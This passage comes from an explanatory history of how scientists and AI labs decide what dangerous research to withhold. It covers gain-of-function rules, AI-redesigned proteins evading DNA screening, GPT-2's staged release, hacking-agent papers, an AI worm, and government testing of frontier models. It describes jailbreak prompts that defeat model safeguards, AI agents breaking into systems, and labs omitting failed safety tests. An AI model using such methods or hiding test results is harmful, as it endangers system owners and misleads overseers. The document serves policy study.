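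Two of the projects it reviewed had passed scientific peer review in 2013 and then lost part of their work to the pause. The group accepted both in 2018 and recommended changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page by the department's preparedness office, ASPR. The department didn't announce this, and journalists found out in early 2019 that the projects were Kawaoka's and Fouchier's. Moving the decision to the funding stage had therefore also moved it out of public view, whereas readers can argue about a published paper.

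In January 2020 the department asked the NSABB to evaluate the rules, but the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the work until February 2022. The board's draft report of January 2023 made 13 recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. The 2017 framework applied only to microbes likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and exempted work on vaccines and disease monitoring. The board wanted to cover a wider range of microbes and end the blanket exemptions. It approved the report with small changes on 27 January, according to Dev's *NSABB Recommends New Biosecurity Oversight Framework*. Some of the outside scientists who had lobbied for stricter rules praised the draft in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to the NSABB Document* (2023).

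Privately funded research remained a gap in oversight. Congress's auditors had recommended in 2009 that the department name one government body to assess the risk of this gap, and they had to repeat the recommendation in 2023.

The Biden administration adopted much of the board's advice in a 2024 policy that combined the separate rules for dual-use research and potential pandemic microbes. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace the policy and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. According to a notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH told grantees it would end funding for such work in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight, and suspend funding for the rest. The order gave officials 120 days to write the replacement, but they took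 more than 14 months.

Meanwhile, Congress considered bills to ban some of this research or require an independent board's approval for it. An article in Issues in Science and Technology (2025) objected that only one of the nine reviewers on the proposed board would have a background in biosafety. More broadly, it criticized both the order and the bill for concentrating on samples and laboratories when scientists now do some experiments on laptops and send the data across borders.

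### What the 2026 policy bans

The White House approved the new policy on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. It replaces the 2024 policy and the earlier rules that the 2024 policy had combined. The new policy sorts research as follows.

| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function: it seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could seriously harm society | Banned |
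| Potential gain-of-function: it could potentially lead to one of those outcomes and to serious harm | Allowed only after a national review body has examined it |
| Research abroad in a country of concern, or by a person or institution of concern | Banned |
| Other risky research in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after a risk assessment |
| Purely computational research | Not banned, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern |

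The seven outcomes include making a microbe more harmful, helping it defeat a vaccine or a drug, widening the range of species it infects, and recreating an extinct microbe. Most come from the Fink committee's 2004 list of experiments to review. The policy also stops listing particular microbes. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a move to judging research by its potential consequences.

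A list of microbes is easy to apply but misses dangers that weren't foreseen when it was written. Judging research by its consequences covers new dangers, but scientists may disagree about whether a project meets the standard. Under the policy, research has the "potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". The policy doesn't define the "substantial risk" that turns reviewable research into banned research.

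The virologist from the start of this history wants to know which mutations let a virus escape a vaccine. She can read the genomes of strains from patients without making the virus more dangerous. If she wants to put candidate mutations into a live virus to see which ones defeat the vaccine, she is seeking one of the seven outcomes, and she probably can't use federal money if the result could cause serious harm. She can still use federal money to predict the mutations with a computer model, because the policy doesn't ban purely computational work. Her prediction would be less reliable than an experiment, but it wouldn't create a dangerous strain.

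If an experiment unexpectedly turns out to be dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher has to stop and tell her university and funder within 24 hours. This partly addresses the problem raised by the mousepox experiment, because officials find out before a manuscript reaches a journal, although the researcher already knows the result by then.

### Advisers, papers and computers under the policy

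The national review body makes recommendations, and the funding agency decides. The review body's members will be officials and experts in fields from molecular biology to law enforcement. The government must publish their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Outsiders learned less than this about the 2017 group. Intelligence and defence agencies can contribute information. These rules address some of Michael Osterholm's complaints about the H5N1 meeting in 2012, though the field is still small.

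The policy describes the new review body as an "independent third-party" one but reserves no seats for scientists from outside the government. It also doesn't mention the NSABB, which had advised on policy as a whole and could say publicly that the rules were wrong. The new body reviews individual proposals and reports each year on its recommendations.

Journals keep control over what they print. If a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions and any limits their funder placed on information. The plan for reducing a project's risks can include warning a publisher before submission and managing how the researchers share information. In its summary, the U.S. government says the policy is not intended to impede publication. But an agency could write such a plan into a grant, and the scientist would then have agreed to limits on unclassified results. Directive 189 has told agencies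 since 1985 not to impose such limits, and the policy doesn't mention the directive.

For AI, the policy asks the White House science office to convene officials from several agencies to monitor its use in biology. This is a much weaker measure than the ban on laboratory work. The exemption for computer studies made sense in 2014, when a simulation couldn't tell anyone much about how to make a working virus. The case for it is less clear now. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a month before the policy's release, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others had warned that AI might erode the knowledge barriers that keep people from obtaining biological weapons. They asked Congress to require screening of DNA orders. But a ban on computational work would have covered a large part of ordinary biology,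 including vaccine design, and would have been almost impossible to enforce.

The suspension lasts until agencies issue their own guidance and set up the review body, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The guidance was due in mid-November. A week after the deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* was still advising researchers to watch for it.

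### The argument over the ban

NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) set out the government's case in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, arguing that this research can endanger American lives and that everyone who does or funds it should answer for assessing the risks. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson also supports the policy. In *Headwinds and harm*, he separates work on dangerous natural viruses, which he thinks scientists have a duty to do, from work that makes viruses more dangerous. People already face the natural ones, but nobody knows what a laboratory-made one would do. He was answering an August newspaper article in which Ian Lipkin, a Columbia virologist, and Baruch Fischhoff argued that the country needs gain-of-function research to fight pandemics. Wain-Hobson asked for a single example in which making a virus more dangerous had helped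 to develop a test, drug or vaccine.

The American Society for Microbiology thinks the banned categories are so broad that the policy will weaken the response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should fund safer facilities and training instead. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, asked what gap the new review body would fill and who would choose its members.

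Wain-Hobson's challenge is persuasive for experiments like Fouchier's, whose practical benefits were already in doubt in 2012, but less so for the whole list of seven outcomes. Drug developers, for example, often need to know how easily a microbe becomes resistant to a new drug, and the simplest way to find out is to test it. A footnote lets reviewers weigh medical benefits like this against the harm, so the review body could keep the ban narrow. If it doesn't, scientists may drop useful projects rather than risk losing their federal funding for five years.

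The ban's effect on lead time is also limited. A country that stops funding an experiment gains no time over a rival that does it anyway, and the policy doesn't cover private American funders. The ban has a clearer benefit in preventing accidents, because laboratories can't accidentally release a virus that was never made.

### The Paraphrase Project

An attacker who designs a biological weapon on a computer still has to make it. Most laboratories order DNA from specialised companies, many of which use software to check orders for sequences that resemble those of known toxins or dangerous microbes. In 2023 a Microsoft team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, began to test whether AI could defeat these checks. They called the work the Paraphrase Project because AI tools can change a protein's sequence in ways that may preserve its function, much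 as a paraphrase changes a sentence's words but keeps its meaning.

The researchers worked only on computers and made no harmful proteins. They found that the screening software often failed to recognise redesigned versions of proteins it should have caught. They didn't establish how many of these versions would work, so the results show a weakness in the software but not how easily someone could make a weapon.

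They then borrowed a procedure from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw normally tells those who can fix it before making it public. They informed US officials, DNA companies and makers of screening software, and worked with several of them on improvements. In December 2024 they posted a preprint describing the process and general findings. *Science* published the full paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, on 2 October 2025. By then the improved software caught about 97 percent of the redesigned sequences that the team thought most likely to work.

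The team still didn't want to publish its data and code, which would have shown attackers what had got through. *Science* objected that other scientists couldn't reproduce the work without them. Journal editors had insisted on reproducibility in 2003 but hadn't worked out how a dangerous paper could provide it.

To solve this, the team entrusted the material to IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation in Geneva. The team sorted it into tiers by how much harm it could do, from fairly harmless summaries to sensitive data and the working software. Scientists requesting access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved applicants sign an agreement for that tier, which includes a promise not to pass the material on. The arrangement also allows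 material to be released once it is no longer dangerous, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

An IBBIS staff member co-wrote the paper, so IBBIS isn't a complete outsider. It is still better placed than Microsoft to judge a request from someone such as a competitor that wants to show the paper was wrong.

This worked much better than the attempt to share the H5N1 mutations, partly because IBBIS already existed and the researchers themselves wanted to limit access. The bigger reason is that few people have an urgent reason to ask for the data. Each of the 1,000 experts on Fouchier's list would have had to look for the mutations or use them in research, whereas a DNA company only needs the improved software, which its supplier can install without explaining every sequence that the old version missed.

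The repair works only if companies use it. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, writes that under a US government standard, companies are expected from 13 October 2026 to look for sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't resemble anything on a list. Relying on resemblance to a list is the kind of weakness the project exposed. As of 2 October, the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to screen for function. Under a separate NIH notice, federally funded scientists must buy DNA from companies that follow the new screening policy, but only from July 2027.

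### Biosecurity Data Levels

The Paraphrase Project restricted one set of data after the research was finished. In February 2026 researchers from Johns Hopkins and other universities proposed in *Science* that biological data in general be sorted into tiers before developers use it to train AI models. They called the tiers Biosecurity Data Levels, after the biosafety levels laboratories use to decide how carefully to handle a microbe.

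There are five tiers, from Level 0 to Level 4. Level 0 covers the great majority of biological data, which would stay open to everybody. The higher levels cover data that could teach a model about dangerous viruses, ranked by how directly the data bear on harm to people. Data on general patterns among viruses belong near the bottom, and measurements of what makes a virus dangerous to humans belong higher up. Level 4 is for the most sensitive results, such as data on changes that would make a potential pandemic virus spread better. Controls become stricter as the levels rise. At the lower restricted levels, a database might only require users to register and identify themselves, while at the higher ones users would need approval and would have to work inside a secure computer system.

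The proposal rests on the idea that a model can't easily learn what is missing from its training data. Evo 2, an AI model of DNA that the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, offers some support. Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data, and the model did little better than chance at predicting how mutations affect proteins from human viruses. A comparison between models that differ only in their data would be more convincing, and O'Brien and colleagues (2025) made one with language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained some models on ordinary text and others on the same kind of text with material related to biological threats filtered out. The filtered models did much worse on that subject and about as well on others. They also resisted a good deal of later training on the missing material, but they could still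 use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

Evo 2 also shows the main weakness of this approach, which is that leaving data out of a model achieves little if anyone can download the data and train the model on them. Its developers released the model for anyone to modify, and the genomes they had left out were in public databases. Other researchers later trained it further on human viruses and recovered some of the missing ability.

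This supports controlling access to the data as well, but it also limits what the tiers can do. Many laboratories already have copies of the public data, so the controls would mostly protect new results, and another laboratory could repeat the measurements behind those. How long that takes depends largely on the type of data. Reading a virus's genome is cheap once somebody has a sample, while measuring the effects of thousands of mutations takes skilled people, money and often a secure laboratory. The tiers would therefore probably gain the most time for large sets of measurements, and almost none for a single genome from an outbreak, which health officials need to share quickly anyway.

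For example, under hypothetical rules for one of the upper levels, an immunologist might request measurements of how mutations help a virus avoid antibodies, so that she can train a model to choose better vaccine strains.

1. She applies through her university, which confirms who she is and that she works there. She describes her project and names the two colleagues who will help her.
2. A reviewer asks whether less sensitive data would do. She agrees to leave out the measurements of how well each mutant spreads, because she is studying only antibodies.
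3. The reviewer approves the project for a year. She signs an agreement and trains her model on the database's own secure computers, which record what she does and don't let her download the data.
4. At the end she asks to take out three things: a ranking of vaccine strains, the figures for her paper and the trained model. The reviewer releases the ranking and the figures. The model stays inside, because it has learned from the restricted data and might reveal much of it to anyone who questioned it.

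The last step would annoy her most, because other scientists can't fully check her paper without the model. They would have to apply to use it on the same secure computers, much as readers of the Paraphrase paper apply to IBBIS.

The secure computers matter because many people might need access. If the database instead sent copies to 1,000 approved scientists, about the number on Fouchier's list, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of leaking theirs, the chance of at least one leak in the first year would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Reviewing 1,000 applications a year at five hours each would take about three full-time reviewers. A government or a large foundation could afford that, but someone would have to keep paying for as long as the data stayed restricted.

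## AI researchers set their own rules for release, 2018–2026

AI researchers faced the question of what to withhold much later than physicists or biologists did. In the 2010s they usually posted papers online as soon as they finished them, often with code that anyone could run, and governments rarely asked them to be more careful.

In February 2018 Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors from universities, AI laboratories and policy groups published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They warned that AI could help people forge speech and video, run scams on a large scale or attack with drones. They suggested that researchers in especially worrying areas assess the risks of a result before publishing it, and that the field borrow methods from computer security. A year later three of them, by then at OpenAI, helped announce GPT-2, a language model on which they could try these proposals.

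### OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages

GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in a text, could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose in many styles. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full one. According to CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, OpenAI was concerned that people might use it "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI also wanted to start a discussion about publication. In May it announced that it would release the model in steps, an approach now called staged release.

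| Month in 2019 | Version | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| February | Small | 124 million |
| May | Medium | 355 million |
| August | Large | 774 million |
| November | Extra-large | 1.5 billion |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model with more of them can usually write better. OpenAI wrote in its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), that it left gaps between releases to allow time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. It watched how people used the versions already available, while four outside research groups studied the largest version under a legal agreement. In August 2019 OpenAI said that a worrying finding from one of these partners, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change the plan.

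Some of the findings were worrying. Researchers at Cornell showed people news stories by GPT-2, and 72 percent of one group judged them credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of the model on extremist writing and got them to produce propaganda for four ideologies. But readers in the Cornell research found the largest model's stories only slightly more credible than those of the next largest, scoring them 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10. The medium model scored 6.07. OpenAI cited the small gain as a reason to release the largest model.

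The main technical defence was software that could recognise machine-written text, and it wasn't accurate enough. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the largest model's output. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day, 10,000 of them machine-written, and a detector misclassifies 5 percent of each kind. It would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong. OpenAI thought a useful detector would have to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. In the same example, that would reduce the wrong flags to about one in eleven.

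By November 2019 OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had seen no strong evidence that anyone had done it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on its next model, GPT-3, reported more monitoring of forums where people discuss malware and fraud. The researchers had found fewer experiments since GPT-2's first release and no successful use. Skilled attackers don't usually plan in public forums, so OpenAI also asked professional threat analysts, who saw no discernible change in those attackers' operations.

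This is poor evidence that the delay prevented misuse. From November 2019, criminals could download the full model, but they still showed little interest. The analysts said this was because nobody had convincingly shown that language models wrote much better text than existing methods.

By August, OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their own version to show that withholding the original was futile. OpenAI's lead over them was about six months. Conor Leahy, an independent researcher, also announced that he had replicated the model and would release it in defiance of OpenAI. After talking to OpenAI and others, he kept it private, unlike Joliot-Curie, who refused a similar appeal in 1939.

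Many AI researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity and complained that they couldn't check its work. People in AI policy mostly welcomed the staged release, even if GPT-2 was not especially risky. The delay gained little time, because other groups had released larger models by November and the last stage protected almost nothing. OpenAI said it had kept to the schedule to give the field a test case. As a rehearsal, the staged release took little effort and influenced some rivals. Hugging Face and the developers of Grover, a model that wrote fake news, also held back their largest versions for a time.

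### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

OpenAI called its plan "an experiment in responsible disclosure", the computer security term for warning first and publishing later, as the Paraphrase Project did. OpenAI's critics also borrowed from computer security. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that language models weren't dangerous enough to withhold. When his own team released one in full, he acknowledged the dangers but argued that researchers needed access to guard against them.

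Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined whether the habits of computer security suit AI. They wanted to know whether publishing a result would, on balance, increase or reduce the harm from its misuse. Their analysis comes down to five questions:

1. Would attackers get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from each other?
2. Could they use it? This depends on whether they would understand the paper and what else they would need.
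3. Would defenders already have the knowledge, or at least know about the danger?
4. How many more people would work on a defence after publication, and could an effective one exist?
5. How hard would it be to get the defence to everyone who needs it?

The first two determine which attackers benefit. Imagine 100 groups that would like to misuse a new language model. Sixty couldn't follow a technical paper, 30 could build the model from the paper but wouldn't have thought of it, and ten could have done everything themselves. The paper helps only the 30, who are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". If the researchers also release the trained model, perhaps 50 of the 60 can use it too, so whether to release the model is a separate decision from whether to publish the paper.

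Researchers often justify publishing by arguing that somebody else will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe propose that each researcher ignore this argument and ask what she would want the whole field to do. If five laboratories each publish because they expect the other four to, the result is published even if all five would have preferred that it be withheld. The rule is good for a laboratory whose example others might follow, but less useful to a researcher whose rival has already submitted a paper, because withholding her own would barely delay the result.

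The answers to these questions tend to favor disclosing software flaws. Attackers have a fair chance of finding a flaw themselves, programmers can often repair it within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the repair. Other flaws are much harder to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He knew of no simple and complete remedy except replacing the whole system, which someone would have had to do by hand in each building.

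Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often resemble the case of the locks, because it exploits ordinary social habits. In 2019, for example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The table compares a method for copying voices, as it stood then, with the flaws that *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes in software that lets AI agents make purchases.

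| Question | Flaws in shopping-agent software, 2026 | A method for copying voices, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Quite likely | Some would, but few could have invented it |
| Could they use it? | Easily if they had working attack code | Easily if they had the trained model |
| Who could build a defence? | The developers of the software | Nobody in particular |
| How good would it be? | A repair should remove the flaw | Detectors raise false alarms, and attackers can learn to evade them |
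| How would it spread? | By software update | People would have to stop trusting familiar voices |

The answers support publishing the software flaws after a delay, which the researchers did. On 6 July 2026 they told the three affected development teams about the flaws and gave them 90 days. They left working attacks and the exact location of the flaws out of their paper until that period ended on 4 October. Google's reward programme for reported flaws declined the reports about its payment software, placing them in its lower tiers, and the other two teams had not responded when the paper appeared. Even a flaw that is easy to repair remains unrepaired if the developer doesn't consider it important.

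For the voice method, the answers support issuing a public warning and perhaps a general description, but not releasing the trained model. This restriction would have been useful only for a time, because companies now sell voice copying as an ordinary product and a criminal no longer needs a research paper.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They left out the other benefits of science, so a paper that would make security worse might still be worth publishing. They were also thinking mainly of fake text and speech. AI systems now also search software for flaws, which programmers can usually repair in the normal way.

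### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, began working with OpenAI on publication norms in 2019. It soon found that AI researchers could not easily copy the computer security practice of warning whoever can fix a flaw before publishing it, because they often have nobody to warn. If a program can produce realistic fake video, the weakness is in human eyesight, which no software maker can fix. The researchers could tell people who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to do that, and asking around for the right people might reveal the danger.

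Partnership on AI listed several ways to time a release. Researchers could wait until a defence was ready, publish in stages, fix a date in advance so that others could prepare, or wait for a particular event, such as news that another group was about to publish. A delay would not keep a result from determined attackers for ever, but it could reduce the number of people able to misuse it and give defenders time.

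Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations. Authors should describe the likely consequences of their work and discuss them openly with colleagues. Heads of laboratories should review the risks early in a project and praise people who point out harms. Conferences should judge how well authors have considered the consequences, and set up a separate review for papers that might be too dangerous to publish.

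The Partnership separated the two reviews because it expected authors to hide serious risks if admitting them could prevent publication. Ordinary reviewers would reward honest discussion of risks. A second group, with experts from other fields, would also consider dangers the authors had not listed. It would decide whether to cut a passage, delay the paper or limit access to its code.

It also asked authors to report how much computing power they had used. Other scientists can use this figure to judge what it would take to repeat the work, and reviewers can use it to estimate how many attackers could afford to. It is one of the few pieces of evidence about lead time that authors can easily supply, although attackers can read it too.

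The Partnership suggested that the field consider an advisory body like the biosecurity board that reviewed the H5N1 papers. It had doubts about the model because that board had reversed its first recommendation before anyone could learn whether the journals would follow it. Such a body would also have had authority in only one country. Meanwhile, NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had required authors in 2020 to discuss the broader impact of their work, and had introduced a checklist in 2021.

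### What authors of hacking research report

Authors who are asked to discuss risks may still do nothing about them. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, revised 2026) examines papers on AI agents that break into computer systems. Security testers use these agents to find weaknesses before criminals do, but anyone who obtains one can use it to attack other systems.

The researchers searched a publication database, then looked for papers citing two early works on the subject. This gave them 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, each presenting a working agent with test results. They scored each paper on points such as whether it mentioned misuse, released its code or advised defenders. They counted three things as concrete countermeasures: telling a company about a flaw or a way around its model's safeguards, restricting access for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific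 to AI attackers.

| What the authors reported | Papers |
|---|---|
| Protecting their own test environment or immediate targets | 49 of 54 |
| Recognising that others could misuse the work | 31 of 54 |
| Releasing the source code | 21 of 54 |
| Taking a concrete countermeasure | 8 of 54 |
| Telling the model's developer how they got around its safeguards | 0 of the 9 that did so |

Fifty-seven percent of the papers recognised the dual-use problem, and 15 percent reported doing something specific about it. Only seven of the 31 papers that recognised the problem reported a concrete countermeasure. Researchers who released code or attack prompts were more likely to mention misuse than those who didn't, which suggests that many considered a warning sufficient.

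The study could count only what authors reported. In 23 papers, the authors didn't say whether the code was available, and some may have withheld it deliberately. If all of them did, and if general advice such as keeping systems up to date also counts, 38 of the 54 papers contained a countermeasure. Those assumptions are generous, but the true figure could well be higher than 15 percent.

By 2026, six leading security conferences had ethics requirements and reserved the right to reject papers that ignored them. Of these, only USENIX Security required every author to list either countermeasures or the remaining risks. Happe and Cito suspect that papers will still leave out countermeasures, because authors can satisfy most of the new rules by describing potential harm.

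For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another. They built it in an isolated test network to show that the threat was real, and deliberately didn't improve its ability to hide because they didn't need that to make their point.

Before releasing the paper in June 2026, they consulted several offices at the University of Toronto and informed several Canadian government bodies. They then removed details of the method and the software. For each detail, they considered whether other researchers could still understand the threat without it. They plan to publish the test environment but give the worm itself only to researchers the university has vetted. This is a form of managed access like the one for the Paraphrase Project's data.

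Readers can see what kinds of detail the authors left out and why, but not who at the university advised them, whether anyone disagreed, or whether anyone had the power to stop publication. The access scheme was unfinished when the paper appeared, so other scientists could not yet check the most sensitive part of the work.

### A committee that has to sign

The following month, Navaie (2026) proposed a procedure for withholding parts of AI safety research, in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. It would fill most of these gaps. He worries that without such a procedure, researchers could use the danger of a result as an excuse to hide whatever they liked.

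Navaie allows four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with sensitive parts removed, access for approved outsiders, and delayed release. A committee of at least three people chooses between them. It includes the scientist who led the research, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert. A company may use its own safety team as the expert if the knowledge is proprietary, but it still needs a named outside reviewer when it claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic failure. A standing body must decide and keep minutes when claims will be used to justify releasing a system or making government policy.

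The committee completes and signs a form with five parts:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
2. how plausible this is, and how much harm it would do;
3. whether removing details or limiting access would reduce the danger;
4. which level of disclosure applies;
5. the date or condition for reconsidering the decision.

If any part is missing, the committee should reject the restriction. This puts the burden of proof on those who seek secrecy, as the National Academy of Sciences had wanted for nuclear information in 1995.

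Suppose a graduate student finds a set of prompts that defeats the safeguards on several companies' models. The three committee members are her supervisor, a safety researcher from another group and an outside security expert. They decide that she should publish the finding and the success rates, send the prompts to the companies, and let approved researchers test them. They will reconsider in six months. A public log records the restriction, the review date and who signed the decision.

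If the student thinks the prompts are harmless, she may be able to challenge the decision. Navaie gives this right to "parties" without saying whether authors count, though presumably they do. The student could argue that the restriction is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent enough or, later, that the restriction has continued past its review date. A second committee then reviews the case, and at least half its members must be new to it.

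This is more than the Fouchier group got in the H5N1 dispute, where no formal appeal existed. But the second committee could still include people from the first, and the supervisor judges research that he led. An outsider would also have to contest a restriction without seeing the material. She could learn from the log only that the restriction exists and whom to ask about it.

### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

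Withholding research can serve both safety and a company's commercial interests. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's trained weights, and from 2020 it sold access to the model over the internet. This brought in money and let OpenAI cut off customers who misused the model, which would have been impossible once they had downloaded the weights. When OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023, it left out the model's size, training data and methods, citing both competition and safety.

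Some laboratories have tightened their rules mainly for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter checks on papers and a six-month delay for some generative AI research it considered strategic. The delay was meant to keep rivals from using the work, although it resembles a staged release.

The Partnership on AI had already warned in a white paper that outsiders would struggle to tell real safety concerns from the protection of valuable technology. It described a company that uses responsible publication as a cover for its trade secrets. It also described a careful company that delays a system to work on safeguards, while a competitor launches a similar one without them. A company that fears this has a commercial reason to publish too early.

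Navaie's form can partly test whether a laboratory has a safety reason for secrecy, since a laboratory with one should be able to name a plausible misuser and a condition for ending the secrecy. Withholding GPT-4's size would have been hard to justify on the form, because the number alone is of little use to a criminal, although it would interest a rival. OpenAI could have replied that helping rivals speeds up a dangerous race. That argument may sometimes be right, but it would also justify keeping almost any useful discovery secret, so a committee should ask for more evidence before accepting it.

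Navaie weakens this test by using the same four levels of disclosure for information hazards and commercial confidentiality. A public log would be more informative if it stated which reason applied, or how much of the restriction would remain without the commercial reason. His procedure also covers only safety and alignment research, so a laboratory that made no claim about safety could withhold a better training method without convening a committee.

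### The trouble with self-review

Critics of self-review object that the results a laboratory most wants to hide may be the ones outsiders most need to see. Suppose a company finds that its new model gives useful help with a weapon. The company has a real reason to withhold the dangerous details, but the failure is also embarrassing, and customers and regulators would want to know about it. Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission faced a similar temptation in 1947 and used secrecy rules to hide wartime radiation experiments, partly for public relations.

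A pilot study by Navaie offers some early evidence that outside checks are rare. He read ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some detail, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. He scored the papers alone and the sample is very small, but the pattern is similar to what Happe and Cito found, in that authors are much more willing to describe a problem than to let others look for it.

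Defenders of self-review can reply that researchers understand their own work best, and that a conference can't easily find people with both the knowledge and the time to check it. The Partnership on AI accepted this but still wanted others involved in the decision. One of its ideas was a pool of experts, including security specialists and people from affected communities, who would advise laboratories before publication. They would sign nondisclosure agreements so that companies could trust them with unreleased work. If a company ignored an adviser's warning, the adviser couldn't explain it publicly, much like the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

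Navaie relies more on exposure. His committee members put their names to each decision, and he also proposes spot audits and independent checks on papers chosen by lottery. If a laboratory didn't know which results would be checked, it would have more reason to report all of them honestly. But auditors can choose only from work they know about, so if a laboratory never writes up a test that its model failed, the result won't be in the lottery or the log.

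## US government secrecy about frontier AI models, 2025–2026

A laboratory can leave a bad test result out of its papers, but it has less control over what a government finds when it tests the laboratory's model. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was mainly responsible for this testing. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025.

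### What CAISI tested and published

CAISI tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, to see how much they could help someone carry out a cyberattack, build a biological weapon or cause other serious harm. Companies take part voluntarily. Under agreements from 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the unit access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

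CAISI also published assessments of what particular models could do. In September 2025, for example, it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. A bank could use that comparison to choose a model, and an outside scientist could check CAISI's methods for mistakes.

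However, publication depended on officials wanting it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. The unit also had little money or political influence. It received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

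### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was feuding with the administration. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that some unnamed officials believed this was why he was removed. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then.

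That same month Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos, a new model that was very good at finding flaws in software, so that they could strengthen their defences before others had such a tool. Officials were now worried about what such models could do. Trump called off the first signing of an order on the subject because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, but he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

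*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for AI models.

1. A company asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with classified tests. The director of the NSA decides whether it passes the threshold, after consulting other officials.
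3. If it does, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The company and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can protect important systems.
5. The company releases the model more widely.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to partners, although press reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners' stage may last, so a company that follows every step could wait much longer than a month before releasing a model publicly.

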